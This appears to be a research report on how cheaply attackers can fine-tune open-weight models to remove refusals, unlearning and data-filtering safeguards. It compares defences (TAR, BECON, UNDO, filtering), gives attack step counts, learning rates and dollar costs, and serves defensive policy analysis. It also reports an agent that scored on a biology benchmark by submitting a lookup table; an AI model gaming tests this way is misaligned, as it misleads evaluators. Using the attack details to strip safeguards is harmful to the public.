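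The cost of removing refusals should therefore be compared with the cost of post-training, which is far lower than that of pretraining. In the invented example, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens costs less than a dollar, compared with $167 for teaching the missing subject and $167,000 for training the whole model. If the developer has also published the base model, as many do, an attacker can avoid the refusals by training the base model to be helpful, so they never have to spend more than that training costs, however well the refusals resist tampering.

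However, some developers now use long reinforcement learning runs to teach skills that a base model lacks, such as programming. An attacker who wants those skills would have to repeat the expensive part of post-training or tamper with the finished model. A safeguard that was somehow inseparable from the skills could impose a much higher maximum cost on the attacker than ordinary refusal.

The same reasoning applies to restraint in pursuing goals. A developer may train an AI agent to ask before it does anything irreversible, or to abandon a task when told to stop. The agent still has the planning and persistence to carry on, because legitimate tasks require them too. Filtering the training data can't remove these abilities without making the agent useless. The restraint is therefore only a disposition, and an attacker who removes it doesn't have to restore any missing abilities.

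This helps to explain why data filtering, as Casper and colleagues found, works better on whole scientific domains than on toxicity or a niche topic. Toxicity, like refusal, is a disposition. A niche topic is knowledge, but there is little of it to relearn, and a model may be able to infer some of it from related material that the filter left in. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which models inferred facts that their training data only implied.

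Cybersecurity falls between the two. The knowledge needed to attack a computer system is largely the knowledge needed to defend it, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate them. If it can't, developers who want their models to be good at defence will have to leave the knowledge in and rely on refusals, which can be made to resist only limited tampering.

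An attacker can also easily make up for a model's missing knowledge without tampering with it. Casper and colleagues report that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a paper or textbook containing the answer. For a single question, then, the attacker only has to find the right document. It is less clear whether this works for a long project. Human experts search the literature in their field better than novices, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models.

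### Skill is getting cheaper

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a lack of skill among many users. This protects people only while skill is scarce, and coding agents are making it less scarce.

The best evidence is about rebuilding models, so it bears on the ceiling as much as on tampering. Some developers of biological AI tools keep their code and weights private to make money from them or to prevent misuse. In October 2026, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues published *ReproBAIT*, a test by AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from a description. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that if an agent can do this, keeping a tool private may no longer stop people from getting its abilities.

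The researchers chose three tools: ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape; RFdiffusion3, the most complex, which generates new protein structures; and an unnamed commercial program that designs molecules. They tested two closed agents (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two open-weight agents (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T). Each agent got the tool's training data and had 12 hours on one modest GPU, with no internet access, to write and train its own version. It made six attempts at every tool, three with only the paper's abstract and three with the full paper. The researchers scored every result as a percentage of the original tool's score on one chosen measure.

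All four agents matched the commercial molecule designer, averaging between 99% and 102%, but the measure was only whether the molecules were chemically valid, which is a low bar. On ProteinMPNN, with the full paper, the best attempts ranged from 82% for Qwen to 112% for Claude, and Kimi reached 98%. The original developers' training code, run for the same 12 hours on the same hardware, reached 89%.

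No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by submitting a lookup table of known proteins. Claude's best attempts reached about 60%, but almost all of their structures lacked a common feature of natural proteins, which may have made a high score easier to get. The original code also scored zero in 12 hours, so the failure doesn't prove that the task is beyond the agents.

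The average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool, for the chips and the agent together. Someone who made three attempts at ProteinMPNN and kept the best would spend under $60. Muthupandiyan and colleagues contrast this with OpenFold, an earlier project in which dozens of academics retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch.

The comparison makes the agents look more capable than they are. AlphaFold 2 is a much larger system than the two tools the agents matched. The agents may also have remembered ProteinMPNN, whose code has been public for years. An automated check flagged signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of 24 at the commercial tool. Each score also covers only one function of a tool, so a high-scoring attempt is still far from a full replacement.

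Still, the agents' labour in these attempts cost a few dollars, and half the agents were open-weight. Claude Fable 5, a newer closed model, refused to take part. An attacker can remove such refusals from an open-weight agent, so one poorly guarded model can provide the skill needed to tamper with another.

Experiments on ordinary AI research suggest the same. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. At $100 an hour, that cuts an $800 job to $440, not counting whatever Opus 4.6 had already saved over working without AI.

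Agents are also completing longer tasks on their own. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found fast progress in the abilities that AI research draws on. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had earlier found that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling every four months, and rapid gains continue on tasks where a program can check the answer. Models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

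An AI agent can check the results of much of the work of tampering. It can see whether a test score has risen or a refusal has stopped, adjust the settings and try again. This is the tedious search that takes people many hours when runs fail. Tampering also needs only a small budget. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains as the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money.

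Tampering still requires judgement about which data is worth training on and whether the tampered model's advice about a pathogen is true or merely fluent. Agents have done less to make that judgement easier. ReproBAIT also doesn't show that agents can obtain scarce data, because the researchers supplied it. Righetti and colleagues are unsure, but think such data may be a strong bottleneck for dangerous biological tools, and they expect agents to get better at assembling datasets from scattered public sources. If they are right about the bottleneck, a cost estimate for a biological safeguard should focus mainly on the cost of obtaining that data, which step counts omit.

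## The measured cost of undoing safeguards added after pretraining

Once a model is pretrained, its developer can't filter the training data without starting again. The developer can still add a safeguard, usually refusal training or unlearning, and then try to make it harder to remove. Researchers have tried training the model against simulated attacks, altering it so that harmful fine-tuning progresses slowly, and copying it into a partly scrambled network. Training against simulated attacks has added a few cents to an attacker's computing bill, and altering the model to slow fine-tuning seems to have done little better. Copying can protect a small model about as well as filtering the training data does, but the developer then pays for most of a new training run.

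### Training against simulated attacks

The method that Henderson and colleagues tried on a very small language model is called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). Each round of training has three steps:

1. In the inner loop, fine-tune a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, as an attacker would.
2. After each of those steps, measure the copy's loss on other harmful examples. The loss is a number that rises as predictions get worse.
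3. In the outer loop, adjust the original weights to raise that loss, while keeping the loss on the wanted task low.

In symbols, the outer loop minimises:

loss on the wanted task − average loss of the attacked copies on the harmful task

MLAC also tunes the simulated attacker's learning rate, so that the model trains against a competent attacker. On a question with two possible answers, a model can score badly by always giving the wrong one, but an attacker can then recover the right answers simply by swapping the two. MLAC therefore corrects for swapped answers before it computes the loss.

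Simulating 16 steps of an attack per round was enough to protect the finished model against real attacks that fine-tuned it for up to 1,000 steps.

In 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* applied the same idea to Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Its method, TAR, starts with an ordinary unlearning stage that pushes the model's internal signals towards random values whenever it reads dangerous text. Then come 750 rounds of the outer loop, each with a simulated attack of 64 steps. For biology, the simulated attacker varies between six combinations of data and learning rate. The outer loop minimises:

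λ₁ × tamper-resistance loss after the attack + λ₂ × loss on harmless text

The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂ to decide how much resistance matters relative to general ability.

TAR differs from MLAC mainly in its tamper-resistance loss. Maximising the attacker's loss directly made it rise sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fall again. TAR instead maximises entropy, which pushes the attacked model towards treating every possible next token as equally likely. With this objective, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high for all 64 steps.

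TAR appeared to resist attacks much better than rival methods. It lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 70.5% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Across 26 different attacks of 500 steps each, the average score afterward was 35.2%, while models defended by rival methods returned to between 61% and 66%. However, TAR also lowered the model's score on general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%. A lower λ₁ recovered most of that loss, with a general-knowledge score of 62.5%, but the average WMDP-Bio score after attack rose to 39.9%.

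TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful test requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

In the paper's own experiments, one kind of attack that an early version of TAR did not simulate brought the WMDP-Bio score back to 58.7%. After the researchers added that attack to the simulations, it brought the score to only 29.7%. A developer can make such a patch only before release. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands, after other researchers found that results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's data.

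### What happened when the learning rate changed

In February 2026 Rosati and colleagues published a comparison of TAR with a range of unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each protected model to relearn the material behind WMDP-Bio and counted the steps until its score passed 60%, stopping after 510 steps if it had not. They did three runs at each of five learning rates.

The table gives average step counts for TAR, six other methods and the undefended model, at four of the five rates. RMU scrambles the model's internal signals on dangerous text, and RepNoise pushes them towards noise. GradDiff raises the loss on dangerous text while lowering it on harmless text. NPO trains the model away from particular answers, and NPO-SAM adds a procedure meant to make the result less sensitive to small weight changes. ELM is meant to erase a whole concept.

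| Method | Score before attack | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | not in 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | not in 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | not in 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 23% | not in 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |
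| TAR | 29% | not in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

TAR worked very well at the lowest learning rate. After 510 steps its score had barely moved, at 31%, while RMU's had climbed to 56%. At higher rates, fine-tuning removed TAR's safeguards in 66 to 126 steps, so testing only at the lowest rate would have made TAR look like a success.

An attacker chooses the learning rate, so the smallest number in each row is the relevant one. By that standard, TAR was still the best of these defences, at 66 steps, and ELM was the worst, at 20. GradDiff's 223 is misleading because the standard deviation across its three runs was larger than their average.

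TAR and ELM are best compared with the undefended model, which started at 48%, below the 60% target, and so needed 10 steps of training even though it had no safeguard to undo. (The TAR paper's undefended Llama-3-8B scored far higher, so percentages from the two papers aren't directly comparable.) TAR made the attack between six and seven times as long and ELM doubled it, but the attack was still very short, at under 70 steps against TAR and about 20 against ELM.

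In this comparison, TAR made refusals almost no harder to remove. At the most effective learning rate, the share of harmful answers passed 60% after 46 steps for the TAR model and 40 steps for an ordinary Llama model. Rosati and colleagues also removed the refusals of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in as few as 70 steps by training only a small add-on to one layer.

### The same results in dollars

Estimating an attack's cost from its number of steps requires the number of tokens per step. The calculation assumes that every attack used 64 samples per step, the batch size in TAR's own tests, and 256 tokens per sample, which gives 16,384 tokens per step. It uses the same chip speed and price as the earlier examples and leaves out the cost of labour and data.

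| Training run on an 8-billion-parameter model | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model passes 60% (10 steps) | 0.008 exaFLOP | 1 cent |
| TAR model passes 60% (66 steps) | 0.05 exaFLOP | 7 cents |
| Longest attack in the comparison (510 steps) | 0.4 exaFLOP | 56 cents |
| The developer's TAR training | about 47 exaFLOP | about $65 |

The last row covers 750 simulated attacks of 64 steps each, plus a measurement of the tamper-resistance loss at every fourth step, assuming those measurements used batches of the same size.

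TAR added about six cents to the price of a successful attack. If the real batches were ten times as large, it would have added about 60 cents. Finding the right learning rate costs only a little more than using it. All fifteen attacks on TAR, three runs at each of five learning rates, cost less than $3 in total.

These are tiny fractions of the cost of retraining. On the invented model with 10 billion parameters, a 66-step attack would cost about 9 cents, less than a millionth of the $167,000 cost of training it. The attacker's labour costs far more, but TAR adds to that cost only if the attacker has to spend longer finding settings that work.

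### Reshaping the model so that training is slow

Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on a landscape in which height is the loss. Each step is the local slope multiplied by the learning rate, so progress is slow where the slope is gentle. Progress is also slow in a narrow ravine, because a step short enough to avoid overshooting the steep walls hardly moves the weights along the nearly flat floor.

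Mathematicians describe the second problem with the condition number, κ, the sharpest curvature divided by the gentlest. For a simple bowl-shaped landscape and a standard step size, a classical result limits how far the weights can still be from the best point after t steps:

(distance after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × (distance at the start)²

After 100 steps, the right-hand side falls to 37% of its starting value if κ is 100, but only to 99% if κ is 10,000. Several researchers have therefore tried to protect models by making κ as large as possible for harmful tasks.

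Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out a gap in this reasoning. The formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so a large condition number κ allows slow progress but doesn't guarantee it. An attacker can still reduce the loss quickly if the slope near the released weights is steep. They also derive a lower limit, which depends on both κ and the slope.

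Their method, BECON, works on both. It takes one small step in the direction that would most improve the model at the harmful task, and penalises the model if this step lowers the harmful loss. That flattens the slope and creates a plateau around the released weights. BECON also increases the largest curvature and reduces the smallest. Calculating these exactly is impractical for a large model, so it estimates them from the gradients of small groups of harmful examples. The full objective is:

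alignment loss + λ₁ × plateau loss + λ₂ × smallest-curvature estimate − λ₃ × largest-curvature estimate

The plateau term provides most of the protection. Nguyen and colleagues first tested the parts separately in a fine-tuning service, where a fifth of the customer's data was harmful. With ordinary safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Adding the curvature terms reduced this to 20.1%, adding the plateau term to 10.4%, and adding both to 3.7%.

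An attacker with the weights is harder to stop. The next table shows how often Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on purely harmful data.

| Attack | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 passes through the data, rate 10⁻⁵ | 43% | 13% | 1% |
| 20 passes, rate 10⁻⁵ | 55% | 16% | 27% |
| 100 passes, rate 10⁻⁵ | 55% | 56% | 53% |
| 5 passes, rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 56% | 10% | 34% |
| 5 passes, rate 10⁻⁴ | 56% | 55% | 48% |

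BECON adds only a few failed runs to the compute an attacker needs. In the first three rows, five passes achieve almost nothing, and the attacker has to make many more to get past half. But the last row shows nearly the same result from five passes at a higher learning rate, which needs no extra compute. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

BECON did better at protecting unlearned knowledge, though the attacks were very weak. Unlearning with NPO brought the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, down to about 26%. Fine-tuning on just 60 samples of the unlearned material brought it back to 63% without BECON and to 36% with it. If each sample had 1,000 tokens, one pass through all 60 would cost about a third of a cent, so an attacker with a dollar could do far more fine-tuning than this.

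BECON also has drawbacks for honest users. Llama-2-7B's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%. The protected model learned to solve mathematical word problems slightly less well, though it learned to classify news stories slightly better.

### Copying the model into a damaged network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that suggests why unlearned knowledge comes back so quickly. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both Korean and English text.

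When fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. But a network that had started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model's weights had evidently kept traces of Korean that its behaviour no longer showed. Even perfect unlearning of behaviour is therefore not enough, and better training of the same kind won't fix this weakness in methods that only adjust a model's outputs.

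The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to unlearn the dangerous subject and then distil the resulting model into a fresh network. The new network learns the abilities the unlearned model still displays, but does not inherit most of the hidden traces of the subject. However, training it costs about as much as training the original.

Lee and colleagues designed UNDO to let a developer buy part of this protection for part of the price. The developer first unlearns the subject, then damages a copy of the model by mixing its weights with random noise:

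damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

Finally, the developer repairs the copy by training it to imitate the undamaged, unlearned model. If α is 0, the copy is unchanged. If α and β are both 1, the copy is a fresh network. Between these extremes, a larger α destroys more of the hidden traces but makes the repair take longer.

On small models, using more compute for repair increased resistance, as intended. For the Korean task, the two rose roughly in line with each other. With α at 0.6, the repair needed about 35% of the original training data for the language model and about 20% for a model that had to forget multiplication and division. At the strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

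The saving may be smaller than this suggests, because Lee and colleagues counted training steps, and in distillation the teacher also has to make a prediction for every token. By the usual rule of thumb, that adds a third to the compute per token. UNDO has another advantage over filtering, which is that the developer needs to label only about 0.01% of the training data.

The longest attack on the language model in these experiments used about 8 million tokens, under 1% of the billion used to train the oracle. The results show that UNDO can match filtering against an attacker who uses up to that fraction of the tokens needed for retraining, but longer attacks were not tested.

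The success also did not carry over fully to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues were limited to 300 million tokens for repairing the copy, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in the model's original training, so they had to keep the damage small. The model's score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from 55% to 49% with α at 0.25, and to 25%, no better than guessing, with α at 0.6. UNDO made WMDP knowledge slower to relearn, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

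Each of these Gemma runs took about seven hours on one chip, while a 500-step attack took about eight minutes, including tests of how much the model had relearned. At $2 an hour, the defence cost $14 and the attack 27 cents. A full-strength repair would need far more data. If it took 20% to 35% of the original training set, as it did on the small models, the student's share of the training alone would cost roughly $6,700 to $11,700.

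### When such a defence is worth its price

UNDO at full strength would cost the developer of the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model between $100,000 and $134,000, and would make the model about as resistant as one trained on filtered data. In the earlier example, an attacker who had the right text could teach such a model the missing subject for $167, so the developer would spend 600 to 800 times as much as the attacker. With TAR, the developer would spend about 900 times as much.

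Those ratios look terrible, but a high ratio doesn't by itself make a defence a bad buy. The developer is paying to prevent harm, and how much it prevents depends on who gives up. A defence is worthwhile if:

attackers deterred × average harm each would have done > cost of the defence + usefulness lost

Suppose UNDO costs $130,000 and raises the price of an attack from $1 to $167. If this deters four people who would each have done $50,000 of damage, it prevents $200,000 of harm and pays for itself, as long as the model loses less than $70,000 of its usefulness. If one person pays the $167 and uploads the resulting model, the defence may deter nobody. TAR's six cents wouldn't deter anyone even if the defence were free to apply, so no ratio would be low enough for TAR.

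The ratio matters more when a developer wants to increase protection. Neither TAR nor UNDO lets a developer add much protection with little extra compute. TAR's resistance lasted longer when the researchers lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64, but this also increased the developer's compute. On the Korean task, UNDO's resistance grew roughly in proportion to the compute used, and it cannot exceed the resistance of a freshly trained network.

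UNDO makes the most financial sense for a developer who was going to distil the model anyway. Lee and colleagues note that companies already do this to produce smaller models that are cheaper to run. For such a company, the only extra expense is the unlearning beforehand. Unlearning with 10 million tokens would cost less than a dollar on the hypothetical model, and an attacker would then need $167 to restore the removed knowledge. Removing the safeguard would therefore cost more than adding it, if the paper's results on models with at most 300 million parameters also hold for models large enough to be dangerous.

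## The measured cost of undoing pretraining data filtering

In tests, models trained on filtered data have resisted far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added later, but undoing the filtering is still cheap. In the two longest tests so far, one on language models and one on protein models, the attack used less than half a percent of the original training compute and under $100 of chip time. Shorter attacks on the same language model appear to have succeeded for cents, though the tests were different.

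### A language model that never read the material

The main evidence on language models comes from *Deep Ignorance*. Its researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some models saw ordinary text, and others saw text without documents on biological threats. The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents related to WMDP-Bio. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training set. About 92% did.
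2. A small neural network, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges dangerous.

For the most strictly filtered model, the researchers skipped the second filtering stage and removed everything the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. That must have included plenty of harmless biology, but they saw no damage to the model's other abilities on standard tests.

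Filtering is much cheaper for the developer than UNDO, which at full strength costs most of what a new training run would. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which comes to $5,760 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed in earlier examples. The developer can also reuse the filtered text for later models.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two passes through the 24,453 documents, a total of 305 million tokens in about 9,300 steps, which the paper rounds to 10,000. The filtered models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, a test of accidental tampering, restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals on dangerous topics.

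Since every token passes through the same model, the number of parameters cancels out of the cost fraction:

cost fraction = 305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

The longest attack used 305 million tokens and about 1/1,800 of the compute of the original training run. *Deep Ignorance* presents 305 million tokens as an amount the models withstood, but other researchers treat it as roughly the amount needed to restore the lost knowledge. The fraction of the original compute needed to restore it could be higher if the models were still well short of full recovery when the attack ended, or lower if a better attack exists.

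### Why one estimate says $50 and another $200

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of this attack at about $50. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts it at about $200.

The gap probably comes from an ambiguous sentence in *Deep Ignorance*, which gives the time for "these attacks" as about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Two of the four attacks updated every weight, and the other two trained only a small add-on. Maiwald and colleagues take the 17 hours to cover all four, so that one full-weight attack needs about 10 chip-hours, at $5 per chip-hour. If each attack took 17 hours, it would need 34 chip-hours and cost $170, which is close to the forum post's figure.

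The lower estimate of 10 hours fits the arithmetic better than 34 hours. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes 12.6 exaFLOP. Finishing in 10 hours means running a chip at about 35% of its top speed, which is normal for training, while taking 34 hours would mean running it at 10%. At the chip speed and price used in earlier examples, the attack costs about $18, or roughly 250 times the seven cents it took to get past TAR.

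Neither estimate includes the cost of the documents. If the documents cost tens of thousands of dollars, as *Deep Ignorance* suggests they could, the difference between $50 and $200 hardly matters.

### Protein models with the viruses left out

Developers of open biological models also rely on data filtering. The $760 experiment on Evo 2 could not show how much of the lost ability had come back, because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison. In a study published in October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same models.

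The researchers used the design of ESM-2, a family of language models for protein sequences. Each letter in a sequence stands for an amino acid, and the model learns by predicting hidden letters. The researchers trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on 315 billion tokens. Their widest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the sequences.

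Filtering hurt the larger models more. With viral proteins removed from its training data, the smallest model assigned the correct amino acids in viral proteins about 0.6% less probability (geometric mean) than its unfiltered counterpart, and the largest assigned them 16% less. The two largest models also became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Performance on other proteins barely changed.

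To undo the filter, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 434,907 of the viral sequences it had removed. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They tested the models only at intervals of 500 steps or more, so each result is a range. The table shows how much fine-tuning the models needed to recover the ability to predict hidden amino acids in the group of viruses where recovery was slowest.

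| Parameters | Compute | Cost at $4 an hour | Fine-tuning tokens | Cost fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOP | under 15 cents | at most 0.13 billion | at most 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOP | $1.00–$1.50 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.13% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOP | $14–$15 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOP | $47–$79 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

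The cost fraction is again the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. For the largest model, the fractions are 0.25% (0.79 ÷ 315) and 0.42% (1.31 ÷ 315). Training that model took about 5,700 exaFLOP by the same count, which would cost around $19,000 at the same price.

These fractions are four to eight times the 0.055% for *Deep Ignorance*, but they overstate the cost to a misuser. The slowest group to recover consists of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. In the 650-million-parameter model, performance on pathogens from biosecurity control lists recovered for $4 to $6. Performance on influenza A and the other viruses that infect humans had recovered by the first test, at a cost of $2 or less. The ability to predict the effects of mutations was also cheaper to restore, at $16 to $23 for the largest model.

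Recovering the ability to predict viral proteins did little damage elsewhere, so an attacker would have little to repair. At 650 million parameters, the models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between model sizes. They also stopped at 150,000 training steps, while the original ESM-2 models were trained for 500,000. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening at that point, so fully trained filtered models would probably have a larger gap to close.

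### How the cost grows with model size

All these models are small, and what matters for a release decision is how the cost scales. A common way to describe scaling is a power law:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^k

Here C is the cost of undoing the filter on a model with N parameters, and C₀ is the known cost at a reference size N₀. The exponent k sets how fast the cost rises with model size. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the cost if k is 1 and quadruples it if k is 2.

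Results at two sizes are enough for an estimate:

k = ln(C₂ ÷ C₁) ÷ ln(N₂ ÷ N₁)

From 150 million to 3 billion parameters, model size grows by a factor of 20 and the cost by a factor of about 51, using the geometric mean of the two ends of each cost range. That gives k = ln(51) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 1.3. The next table shows how much k could change if the true costs were at the ends of their ranges.

| Ability | Sizes compared | k from the middles | Possible range of k |
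|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting amino acids | 150 million to 3 billion | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Predicting amino acids | 150 million to 650 million | 1.7 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Predicting amino acids | 650 million to 3 billion | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Predicting mutation effects | 650 million to 3 billion | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.6 |

For predicting amino acids, no single value of k fits all three model sizes. It must be at least 1.5 between the smallest and middle sizes, but at most 1.2 between the middle and largest. Either the cost rises more slowly as models get larger, or chance differences between single training runs have distorted the curve. The value of k matters greatly for larger models because making a model ten times as large multiplies the cost by 5 if k is 0.7 and by more than 30 if k is 1.5.

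The cost fraction can also stay flat or fall while the dollar cost rises, because larger models cost more to train. Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same number of tokens, so training cost was roughly proportional to size, and the fraction grows only if k is above about 1. They conclude that it does grow, which is clear between 150 million and 650 million parameters. But the range at 3 billion, 0.25% to 0.42%, contains the whole range at 650 million, so for this ability the fraction may have stopped growing or even fallen. For predicting mutation effects, the fraction probably did grow, from 0.04–0.08% to 0.08–0.13%.

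The trend also depends on how recovery is defined. Here it means matching the performance of an unfiltered model of the same size, a standard that rises as models get larger. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each fine-tuning step but need more tokens overall because they have a wider gap to close. An attacker who needs only a fixed level of skill with viral proteins would need to improve a larger model less, since larger filtered models are already better at viral proteins.

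### A different trend in models of medical text

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied filtering in language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep the models from learning it while still letting them learn biology. They filtered individual tokens, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered whole documents, so their method would remove a medical phrase from a cooking article and keep the rest.

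At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute, and both effects grew with model size.

The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model knows on release, not how hard it is for an attacker to teach it medicine afterwards. The filtered model already has grammar, general knowledge and biology, so it can learn medicine much faster than an untrained network could. When Rathi and Radford tested fine-tuning attacks, filtering was about 10 times as robust as a leading unlearning method, which is similar to the advantage in *Deep Ignorance*.

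Maiwald and colleagues say the growing fraction of training tokens they found for protein models contradicts Rathi and Radford's finding. The studies differ in subject and model design, but the amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement. Rathi and Radford trained each model on the amount of text that makes the best use of its compute, which rises with model size. By a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that would be about 1.2 billion tokens for their smallest model and 36 billion for their largest.

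Suppose the protein models had been trained in this way, with 20 times as many pretraining tokens at 3 billion parameters as at 150 million. The larger model needed two to five times as many tokens for recovery, so recovery tokens as a fraction of pretraining tokens would have fallen to between a tenth and a quarter of the starting value. This calculation is rough, because longer pretraining also widens the gap that the attacker has to close, but it shows that both trends could be right. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so the falling fraction may be the better guide to practice, and k would then have to be well above 1 for the fraction to hold steady.

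### Much shorter attacks on the same language model

Two later experiments put the resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models in doubt. Rosati and colleagues tested the strictly filtered model in the February 2026 comparison that also covered TAR. At one learning rate, its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 41% to 48% in 510 steps. At three times that rate, the score passed 60% after an average of 126 steps. The original researchers had used a rate between these two, so they may have narrowly missed a much faster attack.

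If each step used 16,384 tokens, as assumed for TAR, 126 steps used about 2 million tokens and cost 12 cents. That is less than 1% of the 305 million tokens in the original attack. Filtering withstood only about twice as many steps as TAR, which failed after 66.

A score of 60% is an odd endpoint for an attack on this model, because the original models trained without filtering had reached only about 50% on WMDP-Bio when training stopped. An attack that reaches 60% has therefore either taught the model more than filtering removed or made it better at answering multiple-choice questions. The second is possible, because *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. For that reason, its researchers kept only the 868 of 1,273 questions that three other models did not all guess correctly from the answer options alone. They also used a version of the test in which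 the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Nobody knows how the attacked model would have scored on these harder tests after 126 steps.

The February comparison also had no matching model trained without the filter. An ordinary Llama model took 10 steps to pass 60%, but it had far more training to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole difference between its 10 steps and the filtered model's 126 to the filter.

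*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* does compare the filtered model with its twin. The paper's rescaling, mentioned earlier for its effect on step counts, changes some weights before the attack but leaves every output the same. As an analogy, 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both equal 24, but adding 1 to the second number gives 30 and 36 respectively. Rescaling similarly changes how much each fine-tuning step shifts the model's behaviour. It takes one quick pass through the weights and needs no data.

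After 293 steps, the rescaled filtered model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Without rescaling, the filtered model answered 58.5% correctly. The paper concludes that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance once the scale of the weights is accounted for, and supports this with a theorem about what removing information can guarantee.

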